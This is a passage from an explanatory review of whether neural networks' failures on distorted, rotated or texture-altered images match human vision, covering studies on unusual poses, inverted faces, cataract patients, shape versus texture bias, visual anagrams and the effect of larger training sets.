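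Counting images also leaves out their content. A toddler sees a small number of objects over and over, from many angles and in changing light, and can pick them up and turn them round. This may be better or worse training than a million unrelated photographs. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the quality of the data, and that today's network designs might become robust with as little data as a child has if the data were better. They also raise the possibility that people create extra training data by recombining memories in imagination and dreams, which a count of fixations would miss.

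Evolution is a bigger problem for the comparison, because the count starts at birth and natural selection had already been shaping the visual system for millions of years. This makes a newborn's brain a poor match for a network whose weights start random. Huber and colleagues argue that selection would have favoured efficient learning, because a lifetime is too short to collect as many images as robust networks need. Their experiment cannot separate inheritance from experience, because its procedure does not work with children under four.

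*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (2026) reports evidence from much younger children. In brain scans of infants looking at 36 images, activity in a region involved in recognising objects already differed between categories at two months. This fits the view that evolution supplies a good part of what people need. But even a two-month-old may have been awake for about 2.5 million seconds, so some learning from experience is possible. The study also did not test whether activity still differs between categories when the images are distorted.

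Young children do not match adults on every visual task. A two-tone image is a photograph reduced to patches of black and white. It often looks meaningless at first, but most adults can make out the object once they have seen the original photograph. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* found that four- and five-year-olds made large errors when pointing out parts of such images, even after seeing the original. Asked to find a hat, many of them chose a shape with a hat-like outline in the wrong place. Robustness to noise seems to develop early, years before the ability to use knowledge to reinterpret a confusing picture. Evidence for premise 2 from one kind of image may therefore not apply to another.

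### Objects in unusual poses

Noise and blur mostly spoil local detail, but rotating an object in space changes its overall layout. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, made images of 17 computer-modelled objects, such as a fire engine and a park bench, and tested 38 networks on them. Rotation lowered the networks' accuracy by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points compared with upright objects. Networks with the largest training sets generally lost the least accuracy. Abbas and Deny did not test people and judged by eye which mistakes a person would avoid. They thought that nobody would mistake a tank for a shield, as the best network did, but that anyone might mistake a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark when its head is out of sight.

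In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) ran the human test that the 2022 study lacked. They took 3D models of 51 kinds of object, including a violin, a corkscrew and a jellyfish, and rendered each one upright and in 180 random rotations, with no background. They had EfficientNet, the best network in the 2022 study, classify the rotated images. For each object, they kept the upright image, one rotation that EfficientNet got right and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet recognised six of the objects in every rotation, so the final set had 147 images instead of 153.

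Participants chose between two names for each object. The wrong name was EfficientNet's mistake or, where it had answered correctly, one of its next-best guesses. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed each image. All of them then repeated the task with the same images and no time limit, and took about two seconds per image. Ollikka and colleagues gave the same choices to five vision networks (EfficientNet was not among them) and seven vision-language models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and most of the models. Guessing would score 50%.

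| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With enough time, people were unaffected by the rotation, but at 40 milliseconds they did about as badly as the networks. A score of 69.8 per cent on a two-way choice is low, because someone could reach it by recognising only about 40 per cent of the objects and guessing the rest. The computer-generated look of the images does not explain the networks' poor results, because the same networks scored between 91 and 100 per cent when the objects were tilted by no more than 10 degrees.

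The choice of images explains some of the gap. Nearly half of the rotated images were ones that EfficientNet had misclassified, and networks tend to make the same mistakes. The five networks averaged 54.2 per cent on those images and 80.0 per cent on the rest, which are a fairer test. People with unlimited time scored nearly 100 per cent on both sets, so they keep a clear lead on the fairer one. People who saw the images for 40 milliseconds matched the networks overall, but people's scores did not differ significantly between the two sets, so the networks were probably ahead of them on the fairer one.

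People who saw an image for 40 milliseconds also made different mistakes from the networks. All the networks took a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people chose correctly. People had trouble with a jellyfish that the networks recognised. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people glimpsed only the jellyfish's rough shape and colour, which would also fit a lampshade, while the networks could use the fine pattern on the jellyfish's surface. This is a guess from a handful of examples, and the researchers say that testing it properly would require changing texture and shape separately.

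The two Gemini models performed about as well as people with unlimited time, and the reason is not known. They may have trained on more images of rotated objects. Ollikka and colleagues also point out that the 3D models were available online, so the training data could have included them. Seeing the two names may also have helped, since a person or a vision-language model can look at the picture again to decide between "stretcher" and "matchstick", while an ordinary classifier cannot. By 2024, not all AI models failed on unusual poses. However, Claude 3 Opus did no better than guessing, so adding language to a vision model was not enough to prevent the failure.

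It is also uncertain why people need the extra time. A 1985 experiment had already found that people took longer to name a drawing of an everyday object the further it was rotated from upright. Ollikka and colleagues discuss several explanations. Vision may have to accumulate evidence, because the signals are noisy and different kinds of detail reach the brain's visual areas at different times. It may also rely on feedback within the visual system. Signals mostly travel forward through the visual areas for about the first 80 milliseconds, and feedback connections start to matter after that, so a mask at 40 milliseconds would cut the feedback off. Feedback from other parts of the brain and eye movements could help too, but probably only after 150 milliseconds, when people have already improved a lot.

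Premise 2 therefore needs to specify a viewing time. For objects in unusual poses, it holds when people have two seconds to look but not when they have only 40 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues use this to question the claim that large networks have nearly closed the gap with human vision, because the 2021 comparison behind that claim gave people only 200 milliseconds. Extra viewing time does not improve a standard network's performance.

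The repeated test also bears on premise 3. The same people who had often failed to recognise a rotated object after a glimpse got nearly all the images right when they could take their time. They knew what a violin was all along, so a person can fail on an unusual image because they lack processing time rather than knowledge. Whether anything similar applies to networks is a separate question, because a standard network has no slower mode in which it could succeed.

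### Upside-down faces and late-treated cataracts

Turning an image upside down makes faces harder to recognise, more so than most objects. *Investigating the Time Course of Part-Based and Holistic Processing in Face Perception* describes the study by Yin that established this. Participants did worse with upside-down faces than with upright ones, but inverting houses and aeroplanes made little difference. A 2012 review, *A Review and Clarification of the Terms "holistic," "configural," and "relational" in the Face Perception Literature*, adds that objects also become harder to recognise upside down, but much less so than faces.

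An upside-down photograph contains the same information as an upright one, so missing information cannot explain why people find upside-down faces difficult. *Identity in the spotlight* (2026) gives the usual explanation that upright faces engage holistic processing, which depends on experience, and that turning a face over disrupts it. Nearly all the faces people see in everyday life are upright. The effect therefore resembles a network's failure outside its training distribution more closely than the effects of noise or blur on people do.

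People can still see that an upside-down face is a face, but they struggle to tell whose it is. The networks in the sixteen-category experiments, however, only had to distinguish everyday categories such as dogs and chairs. Inverted faces show that experience limits human generalisation too, but they don't contradict the claim that people recognise everyday categories robustly.

People born with dense cataracts in both eyes have no patterned vision until surgeons remove the cataracts. According to *Learning to see after early and extended blindness* (2022), a review of research on such patients, even a short delay in treatment prevents a child from developing the same functional vision as other children. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (2023) reports on eight children. The three with cataracts from birth failed a test of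 depth perception that relies on both eyes, while the five whose cataracts came later, after an injury, passed it. The groups are tiny and some of the children had gained their sight only days before, so this study alone cannot show that the deficit is permanent.

Adults treated in infancy provide better evidence of lasting effects. *Altered representation of facial expressions after early visual deprivation* compared ten such adults (average age 22) with ten people who had always had normal vision, and found that the two groups represented facial expressions differently. Another review, *Global processing in amblyopia* (2014), describes problems that are closer to a failure of generalisation. A group of 17 patients were impaired at identifying faces when the same person's expression or head position changed, and a later study confirmed the problem for changes in head position and lighting.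 Such patients could still detect a face in a stark black-and-white image, and they were as sensitive as other people to the spacing of features in houses and monkey faces.

These patients have had decades of practice with human faces, and they can tell that something is a face. If having a concept required recognising its instances under every change that other people cope with, then under the argument their difficulty recognising a face when the head is turned would count against their grasp of the people they know. Anyone who finds that absurd will want a narrower version of premise 4.

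The cataract studies also suggest that human robustness, for faces at least, depends on getting some visual experience at the right age. Several of the ten adults had gone without patterned vision for only about a hundred days. Babies are awake for an average of 11.5 hours a day, so that is about 4 million waking seconds, or 0.7 per cent of the time that a 28-year-old has been awake. If only the total number of images mattered, these adults should have made up the loss long ago. A count of fixations cannot capture this timing, which has no obvious counterpart in the 7.2 billion images that SWAG processed.

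## What the networks rely on: shortcuts, texture and shape

A network can fail on unfamiliar images even though nothing went wrong in its training. A small invented example shows how.

### A failure that correct learning produces

Suppose that a network has to tell cats from elephants, and that half of its images show each. Every image contains two cues, the texture of the animal's surface and the shape of its outline. In training, texture points to the right animal in 99 per cent of images. Shape does so in 90 per cent, perhaps because some animals are curled up or half hidden. The cues are independent given the label, so among pictures of cats a misleading shape makes a misleading texture no more likely. Multiplying the probabilities gives four kinds of image:

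| Texture points to | Shape points to | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| the right animal | the right animal | 89.1% |
| the right animal | the wrong animal | 9.9% |
| the wrong animal | the right animal | 0.9% |
| the wrong animal | the wrong animal | 0.1% |

The texture and shape cues conflict in 10.8 per cent of images, and texture is right in eleven out of twelve of those. A classifier cannot tell which cue is misleading in a particular image, so it does best by following texture in every conflict. In the other images both cues suggest the same answer, so the best possible classifier always follows texture. It scores 99 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for one that always follows shape.

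On test images with random texture, the texture classifier would drop to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, while the shape classifier would still score 90. The texture classifier had learned the best rule for its training images, so a better algorithm, or more images from the same distribution, would have led to the same rule. For shape to become the better guide, the distribution itself would have to change, for example by making texture random in more than about 18 per cent of the training images.

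The usual training loss is also lower when a network's confidence matches the true odds. In this example, texture favours one animal by 99 to 1 and shape by 9 to 1. When the cues agree, the odds multiply to 891 to 1, and when they conflict, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of texture. A network with the lowest possible loss would match these odds, so it would have to detect shape, even though shape never changes which animal it names. A feature may therefore be present inside a network without affecting its answers, which is a reason for caution about premise 3.

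The example assumes that texture predicts the labels very well. Something similar is true of ImageNet, as shown by BagNets, convolutional networks whose units each respond to only a small patch of the image. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) report that a BagNet chooses the right ImageNet label, out of 1,000, 41 per cent of the time with patches 9 pixels wide and 61 per cent with patches 33 pixels wide. The images are 224 pixels wide, so even the larger patches can show fur or an eye but rarely an animal's whole outline. These scores support only half of the assumption, because they do not measure how well outlines alone would predict the labels.

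### Shortcuts and simple features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions, such as real-world ones. A network that relies on a shortcut can still do well on new images from the same distribution as its training images, so the usual test does not reveal the problem. That test does reveal ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images but badly on new ones from the same distribution.

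The texture rule and LeNet-5's apparent reliance on light ink are both shortcuts by this definition. But whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on the test. If texture were reliable on every test, it would not be a shortcut. Whether a network that follows a shortcut has a different concept depends on what concepts are.

In the cats-and-elephants example, the network relies on texture because texture predicts the label better than shape does. When two features predict the label equally well, training error doesn't favour either. In *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) created this situation with handwritten digits, giving each digit its own colour so that colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. They trained a BagNet and a standard convolutional network together and penalised them for learning the same features.

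They then shuffled the colours. The BagNet's accuracy fell to 10 per cent, which is chance for ten digits, and its mistakes followed the shuffled colours. The other network scored 42.6 per cent. When the researchers removed the shapes and left only colour, the BagNet scored 80.17 per cent and the other network 21.67 per cent. Both had trained on the same digits, so the difference must come from their designs and the penalty.

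A feature's simplicity also seems to affect whether networks rely on it. Shah and colleagues, cited in *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), found that convolutional networks learned simple predictive features and ignored more complex ones. Colour and texture are simple in that a small patch is enough to detect them, whereas detecting an outline means combining information from across the image. *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* reports consistent results from simulations using altered versions of small colour photographs, in which standard networks showed no preference for shape.

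*Feature blindness* also describes experiments on people, who had a different limitation. Participants relied on global features, such as shape or overall colour, and struggled to learn other features that were easy to see and highly predictive. Even after the experimenters pointed out the relevant feature, participants could not learn to sort objects by the location of a patch or the colour of one segment.

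This suggests that some of people's robustness may come from difficulty learning textures. In the cats-and-elephants example, someone who was bad at learning textures would rely on shape instead. They would score nine percentage points lower than the network on the original images, but 40 points higher once the textures became random. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people's preference for shape may help them with distorted images, though their experiments do not test this.

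### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, produced images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.) The researchers used style transfer, which combines the layout of one picture with the surface appearance of another. This technique runs both pictures through a trained network. It keeps the first picture's filter responses and their positions, but for the second it records only which filters tend to respond together, not where. It then adjusts a new image until its responses match both.

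The researchers had considered simpler material, such as sketches, but standard networks handle sketches badly because they look so unlike photographs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe how the 2019 study built its set. It drew on ten pictures for shape and three for texture in each of the sixteen everyday categories. These allow 7,680 combinations, of which the researchers used 1,280. They then calculated each viewer's shape bias:

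shape bias = (answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape or the texture)

People followed shape in about 95 per cent of cases. Doshi and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 followed texture in 70 to 80 per cent. The network's preference for texture fits the cats-and-elephants example, though it is less extreme than in that example, where the best classifier would have a shape bias of zero. It could also help explain the failures on noisy photographs. Pixel noise destroys fine surface detail but leaves the outline more or less visible, so it should do more harm to a viewer that relies on texture than to one that relies on shape.

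### Texture or local shape

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this interpretation. They argue that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline along with texture, so a network that names the "texture" category may have recognised part of the object the texture came from. They also object that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. Finally, they point out that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that were essentially silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

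There is good evidence for the objection about the background. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models on a version of the images with the texture removed from the background, and shape bias rose substantially across a wide range of them. In standard networks, it rose about as much as it does after training on images with altered textures, a method meant to increase shape bias.

The effect of the icons is harder to judge, because Burgert and colleagues' own experiment, which used written names, contained no cue conflicts. People and networks do differ on other material. For *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues rendered 120,000 images of 3D models with substituted textures, and people were much better than networks at classifying them.

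Burgert and colleagues also argue that a network can follow a cue when cues conflict without depending on that cue. A network might follow texture because it covers most of the image, but still recognise ordinary photographs well when texture is removed. To measure dependence, they removed one kind of information at a time and recorded the remaining accuracy.

They used about 50 photographs from each of the sixteen categories. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges reduced the texture, and turning the picture grey removed the colour. To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the nine pieces. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each viewer kept:

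| | Less texture | No colour | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 99.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 92.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 86.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| MobileNetV3 (5.4 million parameters) | 76.1 | 85.9 | 79.5 | 21.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network | 92.5 | 96.9 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 94.9 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

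Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape rather than texture. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) had already reported that networks have access to some local shape features but are insensitive to an object's overall shape. Baker and colleagues later retrained three ImageNet networks to tell circles from squares, and tested them on figures whose overall shape conflicted with their local features. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* summarises both studies as showing that, without texture, networks can still beat chance by using local contours but do not use global shape.

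The suppression test removed much more shape than texture, so it does not settle whether texture matters less than local shape. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of each alteration on 800 ImageNet photographs. By their measures, the smoothing filter, at almost the same settings, left 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left only 18 per cent of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape might have done far more damage.

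The shuffling result is still difficult to explain if networks rely on texture alone. Each of the 36 pieces is about 37 pixels wide, and the texture inside each one is intact, yet the standard ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Part of the loss may come from the straight seams between pieces, which ordinary photographs don't have and which put the shuffled pictures outside the training distribution. Newer training often includes images with missing or rearranged regions, which might explain why it helped so much. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

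Most of the photographs were the ones in each category that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures probably contain more evidence than the network needs, so it can lose some and still classify them correctly. The 80 per cent that the standard ResNet-50 kept with less texture may therefore be too high for ordinary photographs. The selection matters less when comparing alterations within the same network, since the photographs are the same each time.

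Burgert and colleagues' results from other fields fit the cats-and-elephants example well. They trained the same ResNet-50 design from scratch on satellite and aerial images, where categories such as farmland have a distinctive surface, and the resulting networks relied heavily on texture. Networks trained on medical images, where colour often helps with diagnosis, relied more on colour. The networks learned to use whatever predicted the labels in their training set, whereas a texture bias built into the design should have appeared to a similar extent in every field.

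### Preferring a cue and being able to use it

Kim and colleagues add that shape bias ignores every answer that matches neither cue. A model that names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent has the same shape bias as one that scores 80 and 20, although the second recognises each cue ten times as often. This is a practical problem with the 2019 images, because when ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all their labels, they name the shape in only 4 per cent of the images on average and the texture in 21 per cent. About three quarters of their answers match neither. People also give answers that match neither cue. In the error-consistency study, they named the shape in 77.5 per cent of the images, and if that was 95 per cent of the answers matching either cue, nearly a fifth of all their answers matched neither.

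People also find the textures hard to identify. In tests with 88 participants, agreement corrected for chance was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 20 categories. People recognise ten of them mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each image isolates one cue as far as possible. A model ranks all its labels and scores 1 if the correct one comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. Its sensitivity to shape is its average score on the shape images, and its sensitivity to texture is its average score on the texture images. Texture preference is sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

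The two tests measure different things, so the new figure does not refute the old one. In the cats-and-elephants example, the best classifier would be 99 per cent accurate from texture alone and 90 per cent accurate from shape alone. When the cues are presented separately, its texture preference, calculated from those accuracies, would be 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 0.52. When the cues conflict, it would follow texture every time, and its texture preference would be 1. A network can therefore use each cue about equally well on its own and still follow texture whenever they disagree. Kim and colleagues also chose categories with an especially recognisable shape or texture, so 0.49 does not show that the two cues matter equally in ordinary photographs.

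### Visual anagrams

Recognising an object's outline is different from being sensitive to how its parts fit together. Patch shuffling tests this sensitivity only indirectly. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled nine pieces of an image, people kept 96.5 per cent of their accuracy, but this doesn't mean that people are blind to arrangement. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks to learn spatial relations* points out that people, too, can recognise familiar objects from small patches. A better test would use patches that don't identify the object on their own.

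The visual anagrams study does this with pairs of images made from the same sixteen square pieces. For instance, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator produced the pairs by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, guided by a written description. At each step, it calculated a correction for each arrangement and combined the two, so that the same pieces gradually formed both images.

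There were 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model scores a point only if it names both animals in a pair correctly. Random guessing would succeed once in 81 attempts, or 1.2 per cent of the time. A classifier that used only the pieces, and ignored where they were, would have to give both images the same answer, so it would score zero. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, including these:

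| Model | Training | Both animals right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | labelled photographs | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | labelled photographs | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | labelled photographs | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | images without labels | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with text | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | images with text | 77.8 |

The best models came close to the human score. People saw each image for 750 milliseconds, much longer than the 200 milliseconds in the sixteen-category experiments, and then saw a mask. The BagNets' low scores suggest that models cannot solve the task by using the joins between pieces. The test had only 72 pairs, but the models' scores on a repeat with 1,440 pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with the original scores.

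ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet (76 and 75 per cent), but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. A good ImageNet score therefore does not require much sensitivity to arrangement, and training on ImageNet's labels does little to encourage it. Shape bias is also a poor guide to this sensitivity. Training methods that raised shape bias considerably had little or no effect on the anagram score, probably because shape bias rises whenever a network gets worse at using texture, even if it gets no better at using shape.

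The anagram score is also relevant to the failures that support premise 1. Across the 86 models, its correlation with robustness to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Many of the high-scoring models also trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, which could have produced both the high scores and the robustness, so the correlation does not show that sensitivity to arrangement makes a model robust. But training data cannot fully explain the anagram scores. Doshi and colleagues also tested versions of ViT-B/16 that differ in how they encode the position of each patch, and some of those that encode relative positions scored above 50 per cent, more than twice the standard version's score.

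Restricting the patches in DINOv2's middle layers to information from their near neighbours made the model's anagram score collapse. Restricting them to information from distant patches made little difference. In ResNet-50, two images made from the same pieces still produced similar responses in the final layer, whereas EVA-CLIP's final layers responded to the animal and hardly at all to the pieces. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) also report in *When Models See Wholes* that high-scoring models preserve information about position deep into the network while combining the content of distant patches.

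### Features of the object and features of the image

Psychologists distinguish the distal stimulus, the object in the world, from the proximal stimulus, the pattern of light it casts on the eye. For a network, the proximal stimulus is a grid of pixel values. In *The contrasting shape representations that support object recognition in humans and CNNs*, Malhotra, Dujmovic and colleagues use this distinction to explain how people and networks differ. They propose that networks select whichever features best classify the image, while people select features they take to belong to the object.

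People are particularly sensitive to the relations between an object's parts. In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects*, Malhotra and colleagues report that convolutional networks trained to classify large sets of objects do not show the same sensitivity, which suggests that it does not come simply from learning to classify objects. People can also apply a relation they have learned to new objects. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, six participants learned to sort figures by a spatial relation, and did about as well when the figures changed to new shapes or to rectangles.

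The proposal also fits the finding that people struggle to learn predictive patches. A patch that always appears in the same place looks more like an accident of the picture than a property of the object. But *Feature blindness* suggests that people may struggle simply because learning which patch goes with which category takes too much mental effort.

The cue-conflict results are barely relevant to the proposal, although they are often the first evidence people cite for a difference between human and machine vision. Wrinkled skin is as much a property of an elephant as its outline, so a network that relies on texture may be using a feature of the object. The same is true of local shape, since a wheel or a beak is part of the object. LeNet-5's reliance on light ink is a better example of using an image feature, because a digit is the same whether it is light on dark or dark on light.

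Anagrams also cannot show whether a model represents the object or only its image. A model that solves them is sensitive to arrangement, but it could have learned how a wolf's parts are usually laid out in a flat picture without representing a solid animal. A better test changes the image a great deal while keeping the object the same, as the experiment with rotated objects did by changing the viewpoint. People clearly outperformed the vision networks when they could take their time, but not when they saw the image for only 40 milliseconds, so if people do rely on features of the object, they need time to extract them.

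Two results suggest that networks share some of people's sensitivity to shape. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that convolutional networks' responses followed the shape that people perceive rather than the physical measurements of the image. Without any training aimed at shape, the networks also became sensitive to properties that stay the same under most changes of viewpoint, such as whether an edge is straight or curved.

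*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a stronger result, from models trained on sequences of images from many viewpoints, together with information about the camera's movement. Without any training on the task, these models matched 350 people at judging 3D shape in an odd-one-out task where standard vision models do considerably worse than people. They also predicted which trials people would get wrong and how long people would take. Unlike a single labelled photograph, a sequence of views provides a training signal for separating an object's shape from the view of it, because the shape stays the same as the camera moves.

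## Whether more data or different training removes the failures

Most of the networks that failed on distorted photographs were convolutional and had been trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs. If the training caused the failures, convolutional networks should do better with more images, or with the same images shown differently, whereas if the design caused them, these networks should fail however they are trained. This matters for premise 3, because a network that only needs different training has the capacity to learn the task.

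### Fifty-two models and ninety people

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the sixteen-category experiment with 52 models and 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials. They used 17 sets of altered images. Twelve used distortions from 2018, such as blur and uniform noise, and the other five were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. People again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Unlike in 2018, everyone in an experiment saw the same images, so the researchers could also compare errors image by image.

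Of the 52 models, 24 were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The rest differed in design, training method or number of training images. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over the 17 sets. The averages exclude undistorted pictures and any setting at which people scored below 20 per cent.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
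| ResNet-50, standard training | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR training | 1.3 million | 59.6 | 0.179 |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide, SimCLR training | 1.3 million | 67.7 | 0.179 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M training | 14 million | 65.4 | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL training | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
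| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |

Noisy Student, the most accurate model, is a convolutional network, and its average accuracy was far above people's, so the failures are not inherent to convolutional networks. ViT-L also beat people on average, and the best models beat them on 12 of the 17 sets, though Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with more time.

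### Data, design and augmentation

The number of training images had the largest effect. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 52 accuracies and found that training on more images than ImageNet provides predicted higher accuracy. Using a transformer rather than a convolutional network made no significant difference by itself, but it changed how much the extra images helped.

The three ResNet-50 networks are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of dataset size, though they also differ in how they were trained. Going from 1.3 million to 14 million images added 9.5 points of accuracy, while going from 14 million to 940 million added only 2.3.

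A ResNet-50 four times the usual width, trained with SimCLR on ImageNet alone, scored 67.7 per cent, which matched the ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images. SimCLR trains a network without labels, by having it match two randomly altered copies of the same photograph. Networks trained with labels on the same random crops, colour changes and blur generalised just as well, so the absence of labels does not explain the result. A wider network and well-chosen alterations can therefore make up for having far fewer photographs.

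CLIP learns by matching images to their captions, and Geirhos and colleagues investigated why it did well. They used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this network was no more robust than one trained on the original labels. They also tested a version of CLIP that used a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer, and it did poorly on nearly all the distortions. Neither better labels nor training on captions is enough on its own to make a network robust.

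Five of the ResNet-50 networks came from a project on resisting adversarial examples. The more strongly a network was trained to resist them, the worse it performed on randomly distorted images. Rotating images by 90 degrees led to a 50 per cent drop in accuracy. The same training steadily increased shape bias, so a network can become more biased towards shape without becoming more robust in general.

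### What larger training sets did not fix

People stayed ahead on sketches, edge drawings and silhouettes, which have little surface texture; on cue-conflict images, which have the wrong texture; and on blurred images, which lack fine detail. Blur was the only one of the twelve 2018 distortions on which people still led. The pattern fits the evidence that networks rely on local features, but not perfectly, since the models were ahead on repainted photographs, where the texture is also wrong.

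More training data did not reliably make the models' errors more like people's either. Noisy Student agreed with people less than a standard ResNet-50 did. On the 12 sets where the best models were more accurate than people, more accurate models did not agree with people any better. On the other five, accuracy predicted agreement almost perfectly, which Geirhos and colleagues interpret as robustness leading to more human-like errors. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because a large difference in accuracy between a model and people limits κ, the measure of agreement. On sketches, however, some of the models trained on more data agreed with people more than with standard models.

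The errors also show how much a network's design matters. If convolution caused the failures, two convolutional networks should fail on the same images even after different training, and a transformer should fail on others. Geirhos and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks. Three were also trained on ImageNet, and the fourth was another ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs. The table shows the error consistency for each pair.

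| Compared with a standard ResNet-50 | Sketches | Repainted | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, convolutional | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

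The standard ResNet-50 agreed clearly more with a transformer than with its twin on every set except silhouettes, where the two were about equal. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that any sufficiently flexible network finds the same shortcuts in the same training images. The BagNet lacks this flexibility because it can use only tiny patches, and its errors differ more. The figures for the twin probably exaggerate the effect of training. The twin was trained on repainted photographs, so it should be much more accurate on them than the standard network, and that difference in accuracy would by itself lower κ.

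### Whether the test images were still new

A training set of hundreds of millions of web pictures probably includes blurred pictures, drawings and silhouettes. If only one picture in a thousand were blurred, a set of 400 million would include 400,000 blurred ones. The higher scores might then mean that the test images are no longer outside the training distribution, and not that the models generalise better. Geirhos and colleagues concede that CLIP's training data probably included many grey and low-contrast pictures, but they doubt that it included many eidolon or cue-conflict images.

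In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this objection by removing the overlap. They used LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and a test set of sketches of ImageNet's categories. About 3 per cent of the sketches had near-copies in LAION, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet. The overlap seemed to help, since CLIP recognised up to 69 per cent of the sketches that had duplicates in its training data but only 35 per cent of those without a close match.

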